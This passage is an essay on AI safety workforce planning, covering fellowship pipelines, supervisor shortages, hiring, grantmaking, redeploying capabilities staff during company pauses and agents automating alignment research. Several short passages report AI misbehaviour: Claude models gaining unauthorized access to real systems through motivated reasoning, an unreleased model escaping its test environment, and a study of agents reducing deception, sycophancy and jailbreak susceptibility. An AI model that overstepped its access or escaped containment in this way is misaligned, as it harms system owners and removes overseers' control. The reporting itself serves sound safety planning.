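An AI safety program could not count on taking over whole organizations of engineers, as NASA did, so it would have to find many of its people through the field's own courses and fellowships. These already produce more graduates a year than the technical field employs, by McAleese's count, yet that field has grown only about 21% a year. The limit seems to be how many new people organizations can hire, supervise and fund each year without lowering quality.

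### From a first course to a job

Someone who can program but has never done safety research might start with ARENA, a bootcamp in London that lasts about five weeks. It teaches deep learning, interpretability, reinforcement learning and how to test language models, and its whole curriculum is public. *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to these courses, also lists SPAR, which offers a first research project to beginners who can code a little.

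The usual next step is a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends several months on a research project with an experienced mentor. People who already have engineering and research skills can skip the beginner courses. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests that a machine-learning researcher with several publications apply only to the top fellowships or directly for research jobs.

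MATS, perhaps the best-known fellowship, began as a student side project and got its first grant, $250,000, in 2019. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100, and it is moving to three cohorts a year, which would mean about 300 fellows a year. *Astra Fellowship* describes a longer program that Constellation runs in Berkeley, and *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* describes one that Anthropic runs to feed its own teams. OpenAI started a pilot in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, fellows in the pilot get a mentor, a stipend and computing resources, but no access to the company's internal systems.

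| Program | Length | Pay | Computing | Total per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | about $30,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month | up to about $67,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $15,000 a month | about $117,000 |
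| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | about $127,000 |

The totals leave out housing, program staff and the mentors' time. Even so, a place in one of these programs costs much less than the $300,000 assumed earlier for a researcher-year. At the highest price in the table, 2,000 places would cost about $254 million.

The time training takes is a bigger problem than its price. Applications for the MATS winter cohort closed on September 6, 2026, and the program starts on January 19, so a successful applicant waits 19 weeks for 12 weeks of training. During the wait, some applicants take a coding test of three to five hours, and interviews and work tests with individual mentors follow. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Someone who applied in September 2026 and took the full 12-month extension would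 finish in the spring of 2028.

Applicants also spend a lot of time applying for places they do not get. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including a work test, and received no offer.

### More graduates than the field has people

In April 2026, Weronika Żurek reviewed about three years of posts and documents on AI safety hiring. She estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs that year, a figure that *Do AI safety talent programmes work* also uses. Many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for. Żurek had worked in AI safety for only four months, and she warned that she might have made mistakes.

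MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If the same share of the people in Żurek's estimate did so, 1,600 to 2,000 would enter the field in 2026. That is at least eleven times the number the technical field would add that year at its trend rate, which is about 140.

Some people graduate from more than one program. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher who had already completed two other technical fellowships, LASR and MATS. Chris Clay, who studied the careers of about 600 alumni, found that over 10% had done another fellowship. At that rate, counting each person only once would reduce the total only slightly. Even if everyone completed two programs in the same year, there would still be 1,000 to 1,250 different graduates.

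Part-time programs such as SPAR probably explain more of the gap. Their participants can keep a job or stay at university, and a second-year student who finishes a project may be years away from applying for a research post. Żurek's total may also include people who studied policy. She guessed that governance fellowships produce several hundred graduates a year, and few of those would join a technical team.

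McAleese's list certainly misses employers, as his readers pointed out. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* mentions a more thorough attempt, in which its writer took part, to find every safety organization and estimate its staff and spending. It expected MATS to publish the results later in 2026. But a larger field does not solve the puzzle by itself. Even if the true number is twice McAleese's, growth of 21% adds only about 270 people a year. To take in 1,600, a field of 1,300 would have to grow by more than 120%.

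Some graduates are not hired for safety work. The 80% figure comes from MATS, one of the most selective programs, which now reports on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The decline may not be real, since the wording has changed and recent graduates have had less time to find a job. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports over 80%, but only for its first cohort.

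Clay also estimated roughly 80%, for several programs together. According to *Where do AI safety fellows go*, however, he found alumni through LinkedIn, and the ones he found make up a third to a half of the total. He also judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. If 80% of the alumni he found work in the field and none of the others do, the true rate is only 27 to 40%. The others surely include some safety researchers, but people who list a fellowship on LinkedIn are probably more likely than other alumni to have stayed in the field.

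No single explanation closes the gap, but modest versions of all of them would. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Graduations in 2026, the middle of Żurek's range | 2,250 |
| Subtract a fifth for people who graduate twice | 1,800 |
| Half go back to a degree or an existing job | 900 |
| A third of the rest choose policy, operations or other non-technical work | 600 |
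| Half of those find a technical safety job | 300 |

If a technical field of about 1,300 people grew by 21 to 26% in a year, it would add 270 to 340 people, so 300 hires would be within that range. A planner also needs to know at which step of training and hiring the most people are lost, because more jobs would bring in graduates whom employers had turned away but would do little for students with two years of their degree left.

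Placement rates can also overstate how many people a program adds to the field, because a graduate who gets a job may have taken it from someone equally good. Checking this means asking employers whom they would have hired otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that none of the programs it examined had published such evidence. Only 80,000 Hours came close, counting 15 cases in which its headhunting led to the hiring of someone the employer was not otherwise considering.

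### Why employers turn people away

In late 2025 MATS asked hiring managers, research leads and funders what skills they needed and what kept them from hiring. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews, at organizations chosen to include AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and says its conclusions about governance rest on fewer conversations.

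The interviewees described a shortage of researchers experienced enough to supervise newcomers. A supervisor can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money for more. Organizations therefore look for people who can work from the first week with little guidance. Since a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare, they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

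This gives fellowships a purpose besides teaching, because a mentor who has watched someone work for three months can tell an employer what that person is like. It also puts people without such a mentor at a disadvantage, even if they are just as able.

At the large AI companies, a newcomer's chances depend on the kind of job. Research teams hire former fellows, and more than 40% of the fellows in Anthropic's first cohort later joined the company full time. But much safety work involves putting methods into models that customers use. An engineer may have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People cannot learn this outside the companies, and it takes skills that software engineers usually develop over years. The companies mostly hire for these jobs from their own engineering staff, so a bigger fellowship program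 would do little to fill them.

Some of the larger organizations had enough experienced people to supervise more newcomers but could not get approval for more posts. Changing the budget rules might help them more than another training program would.

Twenty-three interviews cannot establish how large the shortage is. But MATS has little reason to invent it, since a fellowship for new researchers gains nothing by reporting that new researchers are plentiful. Żurek reached the same conclusion, but she relied partly on these interviews, so her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, Teichman answered that nobody had formally checked.

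### How fast supervisors can multiply

Money alone cannot quickly relieve a shortage of supervisors, because most new supervisors have to come from earlier trainees. Suppose that every supervisor trains three people over two years and that half of those trainees become supervisors. A hundred supervisors would then train 300 people, 150 of whom would become supervisors, bringing the total to 250. If supervisors stay a constant share of the field, the field would also grow by a factor of 2.5 in two years, or 58% a year.

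yearly growth = √(1 + trainees per supervisor × share who become supervisors) − 1

In the running example, the field doubles every year, so it needs four times as many supervisors after two years. If it starts with 100 supervisors, they must produce 300 more. Each must therefore train six people if half of the trainees become supervisors.

| Trainees per supervisor in two years | Share who become supervisors | Growth per year | Field at the end of 2029 |
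|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a quarter | 22% | 1,450 |
| 3 | a quarter | 32% | 1,830 |
| 3 | half | 58% | 3,120 |
| 4 | half | 73% | 4,100 |
| 6 | a quarter | 58% | 3,120 |
| 6 | half | 100% | 6,320 |

The first row is close to the field's actual growth, though this may be a coincidence. Even the 58% in the original illustration would leave the field with half the target of 6,200 people.

A supervisor could plausibly direct six people who can already do the job, but probably could not teach six beginners. Over four years, MATS matched 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, an average of about two fellows per mentor every two years, and each fellow stayed for only a few months. Teaching six people for two years would be a far heavier load. A member of the MATS team estimated after the 2024 interviews that hiring one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers who run experiments, but that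 estimate was for people who could already do the job.

The yearly rates also don't account for the fact that people who start a two-year training period in January 2027 cannot supervise anyone until January 2029. If 200 of today's 790 researchers can supervise three trainees each, they can take on 600 people in the first two years. If half of those trainees become supervisors, 300 new supervisors join the original 200, and together they can take on another 1,500 people in 2029. That makes 2,100 newcomers by the deadline, compared with 5,400 in the running example, and most of the 2,100 would still be in their first year of training. As in the earlier payback example, those late arrivals might take away more research than they contribute.

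Shortening the training period would help more than adding trainees. If each supervisor's three trainees could learn the work in one year instead of two, and half of them could then supervise, the field would grow by 150% a year instead of 58%. Nobody has shown that a typical newcomer can learn to direct research that fast. But some supervisors may not need to be outstanding researchers. Żurek argues that research managers, who keep projects and people on track, need different skills from the scientists they manage. These managers could take over part of the supervision while the best researchers choose problems and judge results.

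### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

In 25 interviews in 2026, 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 leaders and recruiters described how hiring worked. One organization had received 670 applications for a special-projects post. Reading them all would take 56 hours at five minutes each, or less than six hours at 30 seconds each, the shortest time an interviewee reported.

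More applicants did not always give recruiters more choice. Recruiters complained about applications written by AI, including résumés that matched the advertisement suspiciously well. Some applicants could not discuss the experience on their résumés when they were on a call. At one organization, people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go straight to the next stage.

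One senior applicant went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. At that pace, someone who applied in January 2027 would start in September, after eight of the 36 months before the deadline.

Seven applicants described reaching a point where they could no longer justify the effort of applying, and five had started their own projects instead. Seven also wanted better feedback, since many candidates never learn why an organization rejected them. Interviewees said employers screened for signs of familiarity with the AI safety community, such as attendance at its events, and had trouble judging credentials from outside it.

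These accounts probably make hiring look worse than it is. Most of the applicants came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in hiring, and people whose applications went smoothly had less reason to respond. Many worked in policy, law, communications or operations, so their experience is weak evidence of how long a machine-learning engineer would wait. The number of applications and the length of the process are harder to dismiss.

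METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has trouble filling technical posts even at high salaries. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office in the summer of 2026. According to a Chinese account of the resulting article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff and offered up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she wanted a team many times larger and could raise the money, but that the supply of people limited METR's growth. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions they could study and that he would be very happy if the whole field grew tenfold.

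One such post, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), was on a job board from March until at least June, at $285,548 to $503,116. A long-running advertisement does not prove that nobody suitable applied, because an employer may use it to hire several people. But METR has kept raising its offers. That September it advertised a cyberforensics job for $402,048 to $578,583, as Ottenheimer noted in *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a post critical of METR.

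METR's president, Chris Painter, says its salaries are similar to those at the AI companies but come without stock. Stock can add enormously to pay at a company whose value is rising fast. Painter thinks more company employees might join if governments or the industry agreed on clear rules for testing models, and that the field could then grow very quickly. One bill under discussion in Washington would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits.

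High pay may also mostly move researchers around within the field. Barnes has said she tries not to draw people away from other good work. A commenter who looked through METR's staff list recognized about half the names as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, and thought most of them would otherwise be doing related work. If so, hiring those people made METR larger without adding anyone to the field. A planner who adds up organizations' hiring plans would count them as growth every time they changed jobs.

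### Too few people to give out the money

Someone has to decide which new teams to fund. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time on AI safety grantmaking. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. These grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. He regularly saw proposals that seemed worth funding wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them.

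In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The organization often hires fewer people than planned, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

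By those figures, distributing the running example's $1.4 billion over three years would take between 5 and 16 additional grantmakers, a small number compared with the thousands of researchers needed. Grantmaking teams can also grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. A crash program should hire grantmakers first, because the rest of the hiring has to wait for their decisions.

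Readers doubted that the shortage was real. One divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 per grantmaker, which seemed manageable, especially since many grants are renewals. A grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if funded, and that finding a founder for a new organization takes much longer than reading an application. Another reader named five organizations that could each use an extra $10 million well and asked why nobody had given it to them. The reply was that some might not meet the funder's standard for additional money, some wanted other donors, and others were waiting for a review.

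The angriest commenter wrote that an organization is not short of talent if it leaves a vital post empty when even one qualified person has applied. The disagreement is partly about words, because employers mean that they lack people above a standard they set themselves. Coefficient Giving hires some grantmakers straight from university and says that several of them were directing large sums within 18 months. But it can take only so many before it needs more managers, the same limit that the research organizations described to MATS.

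### When a quick hire is better than an empty post

Several of the experienced applicants found it strange that a field so worried about short timelines would leave a job empty for months to avoid hiring the wrong person. Employers are cautious because a poor researcher takes up a supervisor's time and can lead a project in the wrong direction. Under a deadline, though, leaving a post empty also sets the work back, and employers can estimate by how much.

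In a hypothetical case with three years left, an employer can fill a post immediately with someone who has a 70% chance of doing well, or search for six months and find someone with a 90% chance. A good hire does one researcher-year of work per year. A bad one produces nothing and takes a quarter of a supervisor's time. If the employer lets bad hires go after six months and replaces them by the same method, quick hiring yields an average of 2.7 researcher-years and slow hiring 2.4. If the employer never lets anyone go, quick hiring yields 1.9 and slow hiring 2.2.

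So the argument for taking more chances depends on employers being willing to end an appointment early. A short contract with an agreed review date would make this easier, though it would put off some people who would have to leave a secure job. The calculation also omits rare but serious harm. METR studies models that companies have not yet released, and it could lose that access if one person leaked confidential information. Employers have good reason to stay cautious when filling such posts, but less when hiring someone to test methods on public models.

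Some of the organizations MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials so that they could assess more people without lowering the standard. These trials would let them see four or five times as many candidates as the current fellowships do, but would sacrifice finished research. Others thought that even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Both views can be right, since a month may be enough to rule someone out but not to show that they can lead a project.

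Every fellowship mentor could complete a standard evaluation of their fellows, starting with the next cohort and at little expense. It would rate research judgment, speed, communication and independence on the same scale, so employers could compare people from different programs. MATS's interviewees said academic references are of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. Mentors would have to be willing to be less flattering, and employers would have to learn which mentors rate generously.

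Programs could also share the applicants they narrowly reject. Żurek suggests sending them straight to the second round of another program, or keeping a common list for employers to search. She notes that even the best assessments predict performance only moderately well, so programs that reject 97% of applicants must be turning away many capable people.

One experienced applicant pointed to a former US government scheme, the Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national test of whether they could write, analyze a problem and recommend what to do. Every federal agency accepted the result, and those who passed got two paid years to find out whether government work suited them. AI safety has no central employer to run such a scheme, but a funder that supports many AI safety organizations could offer to cover the first year's salary of anyone who passed a common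 test. Each person would still need a supervisor, so the funder should pay for the supervisor's time too.

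## Estimating how many experienced people can be moved into safety research

In the running example, training beginners stops being worthwhile around March 2028, but most of the hiring comes later. Those posts would have to go to people who already know most of the job. Redeployment means moving such people into safety research from other work. They could come from the AI companies' capabilities teams, university machine-learning groups, computer security, or other sciences.

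### The people who could move

Capabilities researchers at the AI companies have the least to learn, since they already train and test models. They mostly lack practice in looking for failures a model might hide, and a sense of which safety questions matter. The companies do not publish how many of these researchers they employ. If a little over a quarter of the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally do research, a share chosen only for illustration, the pool is about 3,000.

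Many employees of AI companies would lose money by leaving for nonprofits, which cannot offer stock. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and once employees can sell theirs, some could afford a lower salary elsewhere. Those who transfer to safety research within their company keep their pay, colleagues and access to unreleased models, and avoid months of applications.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, is one sign of how many people might be willing to move into safety research. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) points out that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. If every signer moved to safety research, they would fill 24% of the running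 example's gap of about 4,800 people.

Even that estimate is too high, because the signers include Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, and presumably many others who already do safety work. If all of the roughly 370 safety staff that Olson counted at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, only about 760 signers would be new to the field, enough to fill 16% of the gap, and some of those are executives. Signing a letter also takes far less commitment than changing jobs, which can mean giving up a research career someone has spent ten years building. On the other hand, people who did not sign might move if their manager asked them to.

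Academic machine-learning researchers are a larger group. Tens of thousands publish at the main conferences, and many know the methods that safety researchers use. They would have to learn which failures matter in the most advanced systems, and most have only public access to those systems. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

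But people who want a field to grow may not want to join it themselves. An academic needs grants, publishable results and students who can find jobs afterwards. Programs like the UK's Alignment Project provide grants that academics can take without leaving their universities. If each recipient spends a quarter of the week on safety, though, a program has to fund four people to add the equivalent of one full-time researcher.

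Millions of people work in computer security, but far fewer have the skills to contain an AI system that is trying to escape. Those who do know how to isolate untrusted software, watch a network for intruders and think like an attacker. They would have to learn how language models are trained and why a model's behavior changes from one test to another.

Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that those skills solve only part of the problem. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after someone misconfigured a test environment run by another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A good security engineer could have fixed the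 test environment, but the alignment problems, which are what most safety researchers work on, would have remained.

Scientists from other fields are the largest pool, but they have the most to learn, because most would need to study machine learning as well as the safety problems. Physicists and biologists already know how to design experiments and question results they hoped for, and mathematicians may be able to help with theory, which few people now work on. Some scientists could learn less by working on a question close to their own, as the Alignment Project's economists do. How much the rest could contribute depends heavily on how well researchers do after a big change of subject.

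### What a change of field costs

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured this across millions of scientific papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with those its authors had cited before. A paper that draws on the same mix of journals scores 0, and one with no overlap scores 1. They then checked how often papers with each score became hits, meaning they ranked in the top 5% by citations for their field and year.

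Papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4% of the time, more than three times the 2.2% rate for papers furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Scientists may change subject because their old work was going badly, so the move itself may not be what hurts them. The pandemic provides a partial test, since COVID-19 drew in researchers who had been doing well elsewhere. Papers on the disease were highly cited overall, but even in this emergency, the further researchers had moved from their earlier subject, the less likely their papers were to become hits.

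Money can also persuade scientists to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers examined how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH offered grants for particular topics. Getting a scientist to shift even slightly took substantial funding. But the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. A safety program could therefore spend heavily to redirect people and still get good value.

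Neither result can be converted directly into output per person in a crash program. Citations measure the attention a paper gets from other researchers, and newcomers may get less because nobody knows them. A hit rate is also a poor measure of ordinary useful work. A safety program needs many people to run tests carefully and report when a method fails, and such reports rarely rank in the top 5%.

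The measure also treats a change in the journals a researcher cites as a change of subject. A capabilities researcher who starts testing models for deception would cite many of the same conference papers as before, so the measured move would be small even though the new work may require very different judgment. The measured move would be large for a biologist, and the warning seems more reliable in that case. I expect the penalty to be smaller where a supervisor sets the problem, but it persisted among researchers who worked in teams, so a planner should not assume that supervision removes it.

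This table illustrates how much redeployment might add by the end of 2029. All its figures are invented, except that the output of scientists from other fields is based on the ratio of 2.2 to 7.4.

| Pool | People to recruit from | Share who move | FTEs who move | Output of each | Equivalent in today's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |
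| Academic machine-learning researchers | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 0.7 | 280 |
| Security engineers with suitable skills | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.7 | 140 |
| Scientists from other fields | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Total | 53,000 | – | 1,100 | – | 750 |

On these assumptions, redeployment fills 23% of the gap in headcount and about 16% of the gap in output. To fill the whole headcount gap, the share moved from each group would have to be more than four times as large, which would mean moving 44% of the capabilities researchers. No ordinary recruitment drive would achieve that, but a company can reassign that many of its own staff if it stops the work they were doing.

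### Pausing capabilities work and reassigning the staff

Geoffrey Irving argued for such a pause in November 2026. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If other companies do not follow, the company can resume training.

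The company would define the pause itself. This makes it easier to carry out than a pause under common rules, because managers can base the definition on existing teams and projects. Over time, the company would work with others to strengthen the definition.

Irving was answering Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*. Alexander uses SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", as the name for a position he rejects. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals carry on, concerned employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and concerned countries should restrict AI on their own.

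Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. His fallback depends on safety-minded companies being in the lead, and they would lose that lead if they stopped unilaterally. Quitting would also take safety researchers away from the most advanced models. Irving replies that this argument fails against a limited or conditional pause that keeps the staff.

They also disagree about what companies would accept. Irving argues that getting a company to promise to pause if others do isn't always easier than getting it to pause. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

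Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Alexander's fallback itself. He argues that it amounts to an openly nationalist race, because in both cases the people who think they are the good side build dangerous AI first. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his second choice, after a pause by everyone, was a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies. So Alexander and Irving both favor some company pauses, and disagree mainly about whether one company should pause first.

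How long the reassigned staff stay in safety research matters more than how long the pause lasts. If a company moves 500 capabilities researchers to safety in January 2027, and each needs six weeks to become useful, they will produce nothing if they all go back after six weeks. If they go back after six months, they will do about 190 researcher-years of work. If they stay until the end of 2029, they will do about 1,440, nearly a third of the 4,700 that the running example adds. A conditional pause is therefore a poor source of labor if everyone goes back when it ends.

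### What the companies have promised and done

The companies had begun to slow down before this debate. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists three areas of work: securing research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning, and alignment research. Two weeks later, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training.

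On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry, writing that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Leaders of some other large AI companies supported the call, according to Gibson (2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

Anthropic's firm commitment that month was to give independent evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei's other two steps, joint work with governments on the pace of AI and coordination with China, depended on other people and gave planners no basis for adding researchers to a projection.

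Two months later Anthropic went further, putting off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capabilities research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great and he thinks it can be safe.

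*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to safety, and that OpenAI had similarly delayed its own next flagship model. AiSeek's news digest *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the 100 had already moved, and that their new work included security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment.

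If 100 people did technical safety research until the end of 2029, after the same six weeks of learning, they would contribute about 290 researcher-years, or 6% of what the running example adds. That total should exclude anyone who works on protecting the model from theft, though that work is valuable. Still, 100 people is more than twice the 40 safety researchers McAleese listed at Anthropic in 2025, and one company found them without a recruitment campaign. Ten transfers of this size would add about 1,000 people.

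### Borrowing people for government

Governments might also want experienced people quickly, especially after an accident, but the US government would struggle to get them. In a 2025 report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues found that most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that federal hiring takes months when a crisis might allow only days.

The main shortcuts for bringing outside experts into government agencies each have a limitation. One law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Agencies can appoint company employees as consultants, but may not give them work that regular staff already do. A third route allows a wider range of work but no cost sharing. Even these routes usually take three to six months.

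Security clearances take longer. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year, and only US citizens can get one, which excludes many AI experts in the country. If an agency hired someone first and cleared them afterwards, the two steps could take 9 to 18 of the running example's 36 months. Conflict-of-interest rules also deter people, since an engineer with stock in an AI company may have to sell it to serve for a few months, and may face limits on later work.

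O'Brien and colleagues recommend a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from different sectors who would get security clearances in advance. They would train together and serve for short periods in a crisis, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The report also recommends prearranged contracts, faster clearances and more government recruiters who understand the technical work.

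The corps would do little to help meet a three-year research target. Its members would mostly be people who already work on AI safety or security, so calling them up would temporarily take them away from their research. A crash program would gain more from copying the corps's methods than from calling up its members. A government that wanted 200 company researchers for two years could give them security clearances early, protect their jobs and settle what happens to their stock before asking them to start. Research on public models needs no clearance, and grants to universities avoid most of the government's hiring rules.

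### Telling a real move from a new job title

The main objection to redeployment is that people may keep doing capabilities work and call it safety. Often this would not be dishonest. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". A team that spent 2026 teaching a model to follow long instructions could continue the same project in 2027 and call it alignment.

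The same piece argues that a pause would hurt alignment research, which made little progress before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because researchers had no general AI system to study. That is less of a problem now because a company that pauses in 2026 keeps its existing models, which already misbehave in ways nobody fully understands.

Outsiders find it hard to tell what has changed. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Another thought a fake pause would prompt someone to blow the whistle. That seems right if the company is lying outright, but an employee who believes the old project counts as safety has nothing to report.

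Team names don't help much either. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the end of a team that assessed catastrophic risks, one day before OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards. Both could be true if the team's members continued the same work in other teams, but a count based on team names would still have recorded a loss.

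For a better check, the company would write down, before anyone moves, what each person works on now, what they will work on next and what result would count as progress. Six months later, evaluators with access to its code and computing records could compare the list with what people did. Anthropic has already given outsiders much of this access.

The evaluators could also ask what the company would do with an unwelcome result. A project to find hidden deception in a model might delay its launch, while one that only makes the model more obedient will usually speed the launch up. If every project in the new safety department helps the next product and none could delay it, most of the staff have probably been given new titles without moving into safety research.

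Estimates should also record whether the posts people left were refilled. If a company moves 100 researchers from capabilities to safety and hires 100 replacements, a workforce projection can still count 100 more safety researchers. But capabilities research has not slowed down, so the move should not also be counted as a pause.

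## Estimating how much of the work AI agents can do

Even with both training and redeployment, the running example would fall well short of 6,200 researchers. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might do much of the missing researchers' work, as OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped in 2023. Total headcount would then be the wrong thing to project, because the program would mainly need people who choose problems, prepare them for the agents and check the results. It might need far fewer than 6,200 of these people, but most beginners could not do the job.

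### Agents working on measurable failures

The best evidence that agents can do safety research comes from a study with clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules).

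Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model. The agents could see each other's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

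A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks per failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

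The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

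An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost $960 plus computing for the training, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

A crash program would eventually need agents to align models more capable than themselves. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

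People still chose which failures to fix, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The study shows that agents can search for a fix very cheaply once someone has defined the problem and how to score answers.

### Judging which research is worth doing

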